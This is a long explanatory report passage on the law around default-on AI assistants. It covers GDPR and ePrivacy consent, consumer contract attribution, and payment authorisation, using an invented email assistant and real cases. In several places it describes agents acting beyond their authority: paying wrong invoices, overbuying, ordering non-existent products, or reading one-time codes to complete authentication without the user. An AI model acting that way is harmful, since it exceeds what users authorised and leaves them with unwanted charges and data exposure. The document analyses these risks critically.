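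Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other companies' websites. Some retailers complained that they had never opted in and that customers could order products that were sold out or did not exist, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*. Amazon says the feature brings businesses new customers. Either way, a shopper's decision to leave the feature on cannot show that the retailer agreed to it.

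### Counting unwanted actions

The email program from the earlier example shows how a small error rate adds up. Suppose its assistant is on by default for one million users and 3 per cent turn it off, while under opt-in 20 per cent would turn it on. In both cases, the assistant takes ten actions a week for each user who has it on, and 1 per cent of those actions are unwanted. All these numbers are invented.

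| Per week | Default-on | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the assistant on | 970,000 | 200,000 |
| Actions | 9,700,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Unwanted actions | 97,000 | 20,000 |
| Wanted actions | 9,603,000 | 1,980,000 |

Turning the assistant on by default exposes 770,000 more people to the risk of unwanted actions, and most of them never decided to take that risk. The default does not change the risk to each user who has the assistant on. Each has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one unwanted action in a given week and a 63 per cent chance over ten weeks, if errors are independent.

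The sum counts all unwanted actions equally, although a misfiled newsletter matters far less than a payment to the wrong supplier. If one unwanted action in a hundred is a payment, there are 970 unwanted payments a week under default-on and 200 under opt-in. Those 970 could easily do more harm than the other 96,030 unwanted actions. The sum also leaves out harm to the people who receive the assistant's messages, including messages the user was happy to send.

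It also does not allow for differences between people who opt in and people who leave a setting alone. Those who opt in may use the assistant far more. If they give it 30 actions a week and default-on users average two, the order reverses, with 60,000 unwanted actions under opt-in and 19,400 under default-on. This is plausible for an assistant that waits for instructions. OpenAI dropped a feature that let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and several retailers said few people were using it, according to The Daily Upside. It is less plausible for an assistant that starts tasks itself, because its actions accumulate without the user doing anything.

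The 1 per cent error rate may also be far too low for people who object to the assistant acting at all. If 3 per cent of users opt out and *k* is 50 per cent, another 3 per cent object but still have the assistant on. Those 30,000 people may not want any of its ten actions a week, which would make 300,000 unwanted actions, three times the total in the table.

Opt-in also causes people to lose benefits. In the table, the assistant takes about 7.6 million fewer wanted actions each week under opt-in. Some of these would have saved a user only a few seconds of filing, but others might have prevented a missed bill. The loss falls on users who would have liked the assistant but never found the setting. They are unlikely to appear in the vendor's opt-in figures, just as silent objectors are unlikely to appear in its opt-out figures.

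## Consent under data protection law

Under EU data protection law, leaving a default setting unchanged does not count as consent. A default-on feature can still be lawful, because consent is only one of the grounds on which a company may use personal data. Whether the email assistant in the earlier example can lawfully be on by default depends on which data it reads, what it does with them, and whether it has to access the user's device to get them.

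The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The United Kingdom kept a similar version after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Contract law separately determines whether a purchase by the assistant binds the user.

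### What the assistant reads

To file messages, answer them and pay invoices, the assistant needs the text of incoming mail, attachments, the address book and saved card details. Almost all of this is personal data, and much of it concerns people other than the user, such as a friend who wrote a message or a colleague the friend complains about in it.

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so someone who uses the assistant for private correspondence is exempt, but the vendor is not. At work, the employer is normally the controller and the vendor is a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's instructions. A vendor that also uses the mail for its own purposes, such as training its models, becomes a controller for that use.

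The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* states that organisations remain responsible for how an agent uses personal data, even when they cannot fully control what it does. The ICO also doubts that members of the public have the knowledge to govern an agent without help, and expects suppliers to make sure the product suits their customers before selling it.

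### Which lawful basis is available

The GDPR lists six lawful bases for using personal data. Three could plausibly support the assistant: a contract with the user, the vendor's legitimate interests, and the user's consent.

A company can rely on a contract as its legal basis for using personal data only if it needs the data to perform that contract. In 2018 Meta had Facebook and Instagram users accept new terms of service, then argued that personalised advertising was part of the service they had contracted for. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, was inclined to accept the argument. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators and settles disputes between them, overruled it. In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million, and Meta said it would appeal. Six months later the EU's Court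 of Justice, ruling in a German case against Meta, held that the data use must be objectively indispensable to a main purpose of the contract.

A contract is a weak legal basis for an assistant that arrives in an update, because the user signed up for email, and email works without an assistant. A contract is a much stronger basis when the user presses a button to ask for a reply, because the vendor cannot write one without reading the message.

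Legitimate interests are more flexible. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concern collecting training data from websites, but their three conditions apply to any company relying on this basis. The company must pursue a legitimate interest and need the data to do so, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. Offering a useful product can be a legitimate interest. Need is harder to show, since an assistant that files newsletters may have no reason to read bank statements. The balance depends partly on what people reasonably expect. Someone who has long used an email program expects it to check for spam, but probably doesn't expect it to reply to their landlord.

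A company that relies on legitimate interests must let people object, and must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It must tell them about this right explicitly, and separately from other information, by the time it first communicates with them. An assistant that is on by default, with a clear notice and an off switch, can therefore fit this basis quite well. But the company doesn't have to show that anyone read the notice, and most of the Meta users in noyb's survey did not remember theirs.

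The table applies these tests to the example. The ratings are rough judgments about an invented product and do not cover sensitive data or access to the user's device.

| What the vendor does with the mail | Contract | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a reply when the user presses a button | Strong | Strong |
| Files all incoming mail in the background | Weak unless the user asked for it | Arguable |
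| Sends replies and pays invoices unprompted | Weak unless the user asked for it | Weak, since few users would expect it |
| Trains its models on the mail | Very weak | Very weak, given the Irish regulator's position |

### Access to the user's device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive also requires the user's consent when software stores information on their device or reads information already there, whether or not the information is personal. This rule is why websites show cookie banners. Consent is not required when the access is solely to transmit a communication, or when it is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested.

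The device rule has no exception for legitimate interests. Suppose the assistant runs on the user's phone and searches the contacts and files there. A user who turned the assistant on has arguably requested a service that needs that data, but a user who received it in an update has requested only email. The vendor could therefore have a lawful basis under the GDPR and still break the device rule. This is probably the strongest objection in current EU law to turning such a feature on by default. The objection is weaker if the assistant works only on copies of the mail in the vendor's data centre, because reading those may not involve the user's device.

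Article 5(1) of the Directive also protects the confidentiality of messages, and since December 2020 it has covered web-based email. With limited exceptions, it bars anyone other than the users from storing or monitoring communications without the consent of "the users concerned". Because "users" is plural, one could argue that the sender must consent as well as the recipient. On that reading, many features that analyse mail could be unlawful, including some that people have used for years.

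### Sensitive data and other people's messages

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special category" data, which include information about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and trade union membership. A company may use these data only under one of a short list of exceptions, which does not include a contract with the user or legitimate interests. For a consumer product, the obvious exception is explicit consent.

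Almost any mailbox contains some sensitive data. In the 2023 Meta judgment, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. Applied literally to email, the ruling could cover a spam filter, so its scope is uncertain. Vendors still have a good reason not to rely on legitimate interests alone for a feature that reads the whole mailbox.

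Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that comes across medical appointments, and notes that the ICO offers no clear answer on how to design for consent in that situation. The ICO does suggest that explicit consent might work if people have a genuine choice, for instance because the service runs properly without sensitive data and offers more personalisation to those who allow its use. An email assistant could follow this by skipping medical messages unless the user opts in, but it would have to examine a message to find out that it was medical.

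The user also cannot consent for anyone else. If a friend writes to the user about a diagnosis, the health data are the friend's. The vendor has no practical way to ask for the friend's permission, and the friend may never learn that software read the message.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) says that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access to private data "on an unprecedented scale", and that the people writing to the user are unlikely to know about it. Several large technology companies had planned to train their models on data taken from private messages through such tools. The regulator told them that this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. It also obtained commitments from several companies on sensitive data, though talks continue.

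The statement covers only training. An assistant that reads the friend's message to answer it and then discards the text raises fewer concerns. The Data Protection Commission said that it and its EU counterparts would keep assessing other issues with agents, so vendors don't yet have its view on that use.

### What counts as consent

Where a vendor does rely on consent, Article 4(11) of the GDPR sets the standard. The user's agreement must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds further conditions:

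- The controller must be able to prove that the person consented.
- A request for consent within a longer document must stand apart from the rest and use plain language.
- Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.
- In judging whether consent was free, courts and regulators must consider whether the company made a service conditional on data use that the service did not need.

Recital 32, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, says that "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" should not constitute consent, so a user does not consent to a feature by leaving it on. The recital lists choosing technical settings as one way to give consent, so turning the feature on may count.

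The EU Court of Justice held in its *Planet49* judgment of October 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent. Planet49, a German company, had run an online prize draw in 2013. The entry form included a ticked box accepting cookies that would track the entrant's browsing for advertising. Entrants could untick it and still take part. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued, and the German Federal Court of Justice referred the question of consent to the EU court. The EU court reasoned that someone who left the tick in place might not have read the text beside it, or even noticed the box, so a company could not establish objectively that the person had agreed. Pressing the button to enter the draw did not count as consent to the cookies either, because it showed only a wish to enter.

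Article 7 requires the vendor to have proof of consent for each person whose consent it relies on. A low opt-out rate therefore does not help the vendor, and even a good estimate of the share of users who approve would not be enough.

A signed contract may not prove consent. *Orange Romania*, decided in November 2020, concerned a mobile phone company that kept copies of customers' identity documents. Its contracts stated that the customer had been informed of this and had agreed, and in some of them sales staff had ticked the relevant box before the customer signed. Customers who refused had to record their refusal on a separate form. The Romanian regulator fined Orange and ordered it to destroy the copies, and a Bucharest court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice. The Court held that such a contract cannot prove consent if the company ticked the box itself, if the terms could mislead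 customers into thinking they must agree to get a contract, or if the extra form unduly restricts their freedom to refuse.

If the vendor of an email assistant adds a sentence about it to the terms of service, a user who accepts the terms has not specifically agreed to the assistant. If an update shows a notice with a single "Continue" button, the user may press it just to get back to their mail. In a workplace, even a clear yes may not be freely given, because employees may fear the consequences of refusing their employer. Asking private users to choose between on and off, with a fair description of both, avoids most of these problems for them.

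Regulators have applied the same rules to default settings. In January 2019 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million over how users created an account on a new Android phone. noyb and the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net had filed complaints within days of the GDPR taking effect. Google said users had consented to personalised advertising. The CNIL found that users were not properly informed, because the details were scattered across several documents and sometimes took five or six steps to reach. The setting for personalised advertising was behind a "More options" button and already ticked, so leaving it ticked was not an unambiguous act of consent. Users also had to accept all of Google's data uses together, so they had not agreed specifically to any of them.

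Google appealed, arguing among other things that the Irish regulator should have handled the case. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, dismissed the appeal in June 2020 and upheld the fine. The users in this case had pressed a button to create their accounts, which is a more active step than receiving an email assistant in an update.

### Limits on a lawful default

Article 25(2) of the GDPR limits a vendor's choice of defaults even when the vendor doesn't need consent. It requires controllers to ensure that, by default, they process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it.

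The rule limits data rather than features, so it does not require every assistant to be off by default. Its requirements depend on how the vendor describes the assistant's purpose. An assistant meant to file newsletters should not read attachments by default, but almost everything in the mailbox could seem necessary for one meant to "help with your email". The ICO warns against defining purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do, and against giving an agent access to information merely because it might be useful later. It mentions developers who want agents to have wide access from the start because context improves their performance. Others would start with narrow access and let people extend it once the system had proved reliable. Starting with narrow access is easier to reconcile with Article 25(2).

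In the best-known case about public defaults, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €345 million in September 2023 over its treatment of young users in the last five months of 2020. TikTok had made the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 public by default, so anyone could see what they posted, even without an account. The regulator found that this broke the rule on data protection by default. The European Data Protection Board required the regulator to add a finding of unfairness because two pop-ups steered children towards the more public option. The pop-up at registration let a child press "Skip", which left the account public.

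The regulator also reprimanded TikTok and gave it three months to comply. TikTok objected that it had changed many of the settings before the investigation began, including making accounts private by default for users under 16. It challenged the fine in the Irish High Court, and the EDPB's part of the decision in the EU's General Court.

The case is only partly comparable to that of an email assistant. Article 25(2) specifically prohibits making personal data accessible by default to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. An assistant that replies to one correspondent doesn't make data accessible in this way, but one that posts to a public page might. The TikTok decision also shows that offering a private option does not excuse a public default, even when the user sees the option during registration.

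Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

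Filing a newsletter has no legal or similarly significant effect on the user. Paying an invoice might, but it is debatable whether the payment is a decision the assistant's vendor makes about the user or an act on the user's behalf. Article 22 applies more clearly to the people an assistant corresponds with. If a company's assistant turns down a job applicant without any employee considering the application, the applicant can invoke it. The consent of the employee who turned the assistant on is irrelevant because the decision affects the applicant. The article may still apply if an employee approves the email. In a 2023 case on credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

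Britain has loosened its version of this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave organisations more lawful bases for making automated decisions about people, according to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*. The ICO says that organisations must still tell people about important automated decisions and let them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

### When an early consent runs out

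Suppose a user opts in to the email assistant when it can only file messages and draft replies. A year later, an update lets it pay invoices. The user's consent was specific to the earlier functions and informed by a description of them, so it does not cover reading card details and bank statements for payments. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent state that if a company's use of data changes considerably, the original consent is no longer valid and the company has to ask again.

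A vendor that relied on a different lawful basis must also reconsider it, check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and tell users about the change. According to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026), Spain's data protection authority warns in its 2026 guidance on agents that adding an agent to an existing service usually changes how the service uses personal data, and therefore calls for a fresh review of compliance. The guidance covers agents that plan sub-tasks, consult a memory, use tools or contact third parties, which describes the email assistant fairly well.

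One instruction can also lead an agent to take many steps. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop that asked 30 experts to anticipate problems rather than measure them. They argue that existing consent mechanisms assume a single event in which a person agrees to one service using data for one purpose. In their example, an agent trying to book a restaurant gives the user's address to one provider, fails to get a table and moves on to another restaurant. The first provider still has the address, although the user might have preferred the second restaurant.

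Recital 32 of the GDPR allows one consent to cover all data use for the same purpose. A user who asks an agent to book a table, knowing that it will contact several restaurants, has probably consented to each attempt. That consent does not cover a step that serves another purpose. In the travel demonstration by Kochar and colleagues, the platform added a newsletter sign-up to the booking. Asking for a trip does not imply agreement to the newsletter, just as entering Planet49's prize draw did not imply agreement to its cookies.

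The vendor could ask for consent again before every step, but Jenkins and colleagues expect that people would get used to the requests and stop reading them, as many have with cookie banners. They suggest that an agent could ask only when it would do something the user wouldn't expect, and require authentication for the most sensitive decisions. They do not specify where to set the threshold.

When a user withdraws consent, earlier data use remains lawful under Article 7(3). If the user turns the assistant off on Friday, it must stop reading mail on the basis of that consent, but the replies it sent on Thursday are still in other people's inboxes. The user can ask the vendor to erase data it no longer has grounds to keep, and the vendor must pass the request on to those who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Recipients may have their own grounds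 for keeping the data.

When several agents are involved, withdrawing consent may not even stop future steps. Jenkins and colleagues point out that another agent might continue because it has not registered the change. The ICO likewise expects complex data flows to make it harder to remove information after someone withdraws consent. This is a practical reason to set limits at the start on what an agent can do, since the right to withdraw consent becomes less useful with each step the agent completes.

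### Unequal choices and American state law

A vendor can ask a clear question and still fail to get valid consent if one answer is much easier to give. In January 2022 the CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them.

California has a similar rule, although its privacy law relies much more on opt-outs. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business may generally sell or share an adult's data until that person objects. State regulations require symmetry, which means that choosing the more private option must not take longer or be harder than choosing the less private one.

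In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency announced that Honda would pay $632,500 in the first major case to test the rule. Visitors to Honda's website had to move a switch and then confirm the choice to turn off advertising cookies, but could turn them back on with one click on "Allow All". The agency considered this one-step difference unlawful. It also found that Honda demanded too much personal information from people opting out, and shared data with advertising companies without the necessary contracts. Honda settled and agreed to change its process, so no court reviewed the agency's reasoning.

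Other Californian cases concerned opt-outs that were difficult or impossible to use. In May 2025 the clothing retailer Todd Snyder agreed to pay $345,178 after its cookie pop-up had, for 40 days, disappeared before visitors could make a choice. The state's privacy agency said the company could not blame the supplier of its privacy software. In October 2025 the streaming service Sling TV settled with the state's attorney general for $530,000. Sling had sent people who wanted to opt out to cookie settings that did not fully opt them out, and had made logged-in customers fill in a form with details it already had. A vendor that relies on an off switch for its assistant should expect regulators to check whether the switch works.

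Many states go further and specify that agreement obtained through a dark pattern is not consent. *What are Dark Patterns?*, a guide by the law firm Koley Jessen, counts 20 state privacy laws, 13 of which refer to dark patterns when defining consent, including those of California, Colorado, Connecticut and Texas. These laws generally define a dark pattern as an interface that has the substantial effect of impairing a person's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Oregon's law does not use the term, but it rules out consent obtained through an interface that has either the purpose or the substantial effect of doing this. An Oregon regulator could therefore rely on evidence of what the designers intended, even if the interface affected few users.

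The definitions generally also include any practice that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, calls a dark pattern. According to Koley Jessen, the FTC's examples include preselecting a default that benefits the company but not the user. An assistant that is already on when the user clicks through setup could fit that description, though the vendor would argue that the default benefits both.

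These provisions matter only where a law requires consent. In the EU, a company needs a lawful basis for any use of personal data. Most of the state laws require opt-in consent for sensitive data, though California's does not. For other data, they let companies proceed until people opt out of particular uses, such as selling the data. In most states, a vendor could therefore turn on an assistant that reads ordinary mail by default, without asking anyone for consent. An assistant that uses health information would often need opt-in consent, and the dark-pattern rules would determine whether that consent was valid.

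### Proposed changes to EU law

The EU is considering changes to several of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and other digital laws. It would have moved much of the device-access rule into the GDPR. It would also have let people set their tracking preferences once, for example in a browser, and required websites to respect them. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported the aim of simplification but raised "key concerns" (EDPB, *115th Plenary meeting*, 2026).

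The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states' governments had agreed a negotiating position. As Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, they rejected the browser setting and chose to keep the ePrivacy rules, with more exceptions to the consent requirement. Under their position, a website could not ask again for four months after a user accepts or refuses cookies. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany thought three months was enough and had wanted an assessment of the effects beforehand.

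The Council's new exceptions to the consent requirement would cover access to a device that is "necessary for the provision of a service", measures audiences or keeps the device secure, according to Lexie White (2026) in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. At present, the user must have explicitly requested the service. If the final law drops that condition, a vendor could more easily argue that an assistant it turned on without the user's request may search the user's phone without consent.

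The agreed position would also give companies clearer permission to rely on legitimate interests when training AI models on personal data, subject to a right to object. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an earlier draft from 21 May, extended the same reasoning to deploying AI systems, except where another law explicitly requires consent. Under that draft, the ePrivacy rules would still apply to an assistant on a user's phone.

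The May draft also contained an exception for sensitive data that end up in an AI system incidentally, despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. Under the draft, this exception should not cover sensitive data collected through prompts while people use the system. It would help a developer whose training data contained a few medical records, but would do little for the developer of an email assistant that regularly receives messages about illness. Processors as well as controllers would also have to follow the rule on data protection by default. A vendor that supplies an assistant to employers could then be responsible for the assistant's default settings even when the employer is the controller.

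Automated decisions have been more contentious. The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions for allowing such decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs in March that governments would drop this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The May draft again worded Article 22 as a right, but its explanatory text said a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make the contract exception easier to use.

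None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree its own position before negotiations with the Council can begin, and Rudl reports that it expects to do so in February 2027. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the package, according to noyb's *Ranking*.

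## When a user is bound by what the software does

Permission to use someone's data does not include authority to act for them. An accountant who is allowed to read a client's bank statements is not thereby allowed to pay bills from the client's account. Data protection law determines whether the email assistant may read an invoice, while contract and payment law determine who bears the cost if it pays the wrong one. A payment may therefore bind the user even if the vendor had no lawful basis for reading the invoice, and a user who consented to the reading may still not owe the money.

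Lawyers call the central issue attribution, meaning whether an act counts as a person's own. Attribution is easy when the user presses "Buy". When software makes the purchase, attribution depends on what the user authorised, and a user who never touched a setting that was on by default may have authorised nothing.

### How far a permission reaches

In *Perkins v. LinkedIn*, an American court treated these permissions separately. LinkedIn's Add Connections feature imported a user's email contacts and offered to invite them to join the site. If a contact did not accept, LinkedIn sent up to two reminders in the user's name. Users sued in 2013 over both the import and the emails.

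LinkedIn asked the federal court to dismiss the case. In June 2014 Judge Lucy Koh found that the users had agreed to the import and to the first invitation, because LinkedIn had asked for permission for both on its screens. But it had not told users on those screens that it would write to the same people again. Koh let the users pursue a claim over the reminders under California's right of publicity, which restricts the commercial use of a person's name. She reasoned that repeated messages could harm users' reputations, since contacts might take them for people who send spam or cannot tell when an invitation is unwelcome.

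Koh ruled only on whether the claims could proceed, and the parties settled before trial. In 2015 LinkedIn agreed to pay $13 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to explain the reminders more clearly and to let users stop them by cancelling an invitation.

The reasoning closely fits an email assistant. LinkedIn's reminders went to the same people for the same purpose as a message the users had approved, yet that approval did not cover the reminders. A user who lets an assistant answer a supplier has hardly agreed to let it pay the supplier. The LinkedIn users had at least pressed a button to approve the first message, whereas users of an assistant that is on by default have not approved even that.

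### Attribution in American law

Most American rules on automated contracts come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA's term "electronic agent" means a program that initiates actions without a person reviewing them. Despite the name, the program is legally a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters' commentary gives the example of a computer that its owner has programmed to order goods when stock runs low. The order is the owner's act, just as if an employee had typed it.

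Under *Section 14*, the Massachusetts version of a UETA rule, two electronic agents can form a binding contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The contract still requires intention, which the commentary quoted by Proskauer attributes to "the programming and use of the machine".

Proskauer points out that this wording assumes the programmer and the user want the same thing, although a vendor might program an assistant to favour a shop that pays the vendor. A default adds another difficulty, because the vendor of the email assistant set its limits and put it to work while the user went on reading mail. With the stock computer, the owner did both. Running the updated program is arguably "use", but it is weak evidence that the user intended to buy anything. The user's position weakens if they notice that the assistant is paying bills and let it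 continue.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2004), a court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Whether the action is attributable depends on other law, so the Act does not settle when a user is bound by what the software does.

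One body of law that could apply is agency law, which governs people who act for others. A representative can bind someone by acting within the authority that person actually gave, or through apparent authority, which arises when the person's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the representative may act. A vendor therefore cannot create apparent authority just by announcing that its assistant may spend users' money. But a user who knowingly keeps what the assistant bought may then become bound by the purchase.

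It is unclear whether these rules apply to software, because the standard American definition of agency requires the agent to agree to act for the other person, and a program may not be able to do that. Participants debated the question at a 2025 symposium held by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for American banks, which describes the event in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026).

UETA also lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel the result if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. For example, a shopper might type 100 instead of 10 on an automated site with no confirmation page. To cancel the order, the shopper must promptly tell the seller about the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. The seller cannot exclude this right in its terms.

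The right covers only human errors made with the other side's machine, so it does little for someone whose own assistant gets an order wrong. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the assistant orders 101 two-packs. The user made no typing error, so they would have to rely on the general law of mistake or on the vendor's terms. Those terms may leave the user worse off, as Proskauer found that makers of early agentic devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did and required users to cover claims arising from their use.

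### Attribution in European contract law

In Europe, whether an assistant's order binds the user depends mainly on national contract law, which can treat the assistant as a tool or as something closer to a human representative. If it is a tool, the order is the user's own statement, even if it differs from what the user wanted. If it is closer to a representative, the order binds the user only within the authority the user gave. In *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, Rida (2025) prefers the comparison with a representative. On this view, a seller generally cannot enforce an order that exceeds the user's instructions unless there was apparent authority, and the user can seek compensation from the software provider for any loss.

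Whether the assistant is treated as a tool or as a representative affects who pays. Suppose a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the assistant buys a pair for £250, another of Proskauer's examples. If the assistant is a tool, the user is bound unless the law of mistake releases them. If it is like a representative, the seller can enforce the order only if it reasonably relied on something the user did. If the assistant was on by default and the user never asked for shoes, a representative would have had no authority. The tool analysis would also become uncertain, because the assistant could just as well be the vendor's tool.

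Rida thinks the ordinary law of agency and online contracts already covers such cases. But in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, the German law professor Busch (2026) says one of the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law is the lack of clear rules on whether contracts made through AI agents are valid and enforceable. Busch's caution seems better founded, since Rida cites no court decision about an AI agent.

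Rida describes a way to make an agent's authority easier to check. The EU's digital identity wallet can hold electronic attestations, and one could state that an agent may spend up to €100 on a named person's behalf. A seller could verify the attestation before accepting an order, and would also discover when a default-on agent's user had never issued one.

Consumers often have a simpler option, because EU law lets them cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, whether a person or a program placed the order. But the right does not cover hotel rooms for fixed dates, concert tickets or fresh food, which are among the things people are most likely to leave to an assistant.

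### EU rules that require an express step

Three rules in the EU's Consumer Rights Directive already prevent businesses from treating inaction as agreement to pay. They were written for human shoppers, so it is not obvious how they apply when an AI agent clicks.

Article 8(2) requires an online seller to make sure that consumers explicitly acknowledge the obligation to pay when they place an order. If the seller uses a button, its label must be "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. Otherwise, the order does not bind the consumer. The EU Court of Justice held in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a dispute over a hotel booking, that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes the obligation to pay clear.

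Busch considers it unclear whether an agent can acknowledge the obligation for the consumer, or whether the consumer must confirm separately. If a user has told an assistant to buy a train ticket for up to €50, there is a good case for accepting its click, since a human helper could press the same button. The case is much weaker for an assistant that is on by default, because the user acknowledged nothing when the vendor turned the feature on or when the assistant placed the order. The seller may have no way of knowing this. When agents order through direct connections between programs, there is no button, and Busch concludes that sellers cannot comply with rules designed for screens.

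Article 22 requires a seller to get the consumer's express consent to any extra charge, such as travel insurance added to a flight. If the seller relied on a pre-ticked box, it must refund the money. The consumer should therefore get a refund if an assistant leaves the box ticked, regardless of how the assistant was turned on. If the assistant ticks an empty box, the seller can point to an express act. The dispute then depends on whether the user authorised the assistant to buy insurance, and not changing a default setting is weak evidence that they did.

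Under Article 27, consumers do not have to pay for goods or services they never requested, and their silence does not count as acceptance. In 2018 the Court of Justice considered the related ban on demanding payment for unsolicited products in a case about two Italian mobile operators, Wind and Vodafone, which had sold SIM cards with paid internet and voicemail services already activated. The Court held that this was unsolicited supply if the operators had not properly told buyers about the services and their cost, even though buyers could have turned the services off.

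A vendor that turned on a paid assistant in an update and began charging without explaining the cost would be in much the same position. The rule is less useful against a shop that receives an order from the assistant, because from the shop's point of view someone did request the goods. The user would do better to argue that they never authorised the order and so have no contract.

### When a payment counts as authorised

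Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way they agreed with their bank. For most electronic payments, the bank must also use strong customer authentication, which requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the payer knows (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the bank must link the authentication to the exact amount and payee. In effect, the law requires a confirmation prompt even when a default-on assistant starts the payment.

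However, banks may skip strong authentication for some payments under €30, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, payments to payees the user has marked as trusted, and payments they assess as low-risk. A default-on assistant could therefore make small payments without the user seeing a prompt. If the bank did not require strong authentication for an unauthorised payment, the payer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment.

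An assistant that reads the user's mail and messages might also find one-time codes and complete the authentication without the user. A bank could argue that a user who deliberately gave an agent this access was grossly negligent, which can make the user liable for the whole loss. That argument is harder to make against someone who received the agent in an update.

In the United States, much depends on whether the user gave someone else access to the account. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Its definitions section, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes as *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code, unless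 the consumer has told the bank that the person may no longer make them. Under the CFPB's official commentary, a consumer who gives a relative a card and permission to use it is fully liable if the relative overspends. A transfer by someone who obtained the card through fraud still counts as unauthorised.

Lawyers and bankers disagree about how clearly this applies to AI. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the position between user and bank "largely settled", because users who hand over their credentials to a human or an AI are responsible for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it uncertain, and asks whether authorising an AI agent to use an account amounts to giving it an access device.

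Goodwin's view is convincing when a user has connected a card to a shopping agent, but less so for the email assistant, whose user may have saved a card years ago to pay for extra storage. The exclusion could apply on a literal reading, since the user did furnish the card to the vendor. But the commentary describes a consumer who also grants authority to make transfers, and a user hardly grants that authority by leaving a setting unchanged. American regulators relied on a similar distinction between storing a card and approving a charge in their cases over children's in-app purchases.

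The definition of "person" in Regulation E creates another uncertainty. It covers human beings and organisations, so it includes the vendor but not the vendor's software. A bank could argue that the software was the user's tool, and that the user therefore initiated the payment.

Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. A charge is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Consumers can also dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant usually bears the loss.

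### Who pays for one wrong invoice

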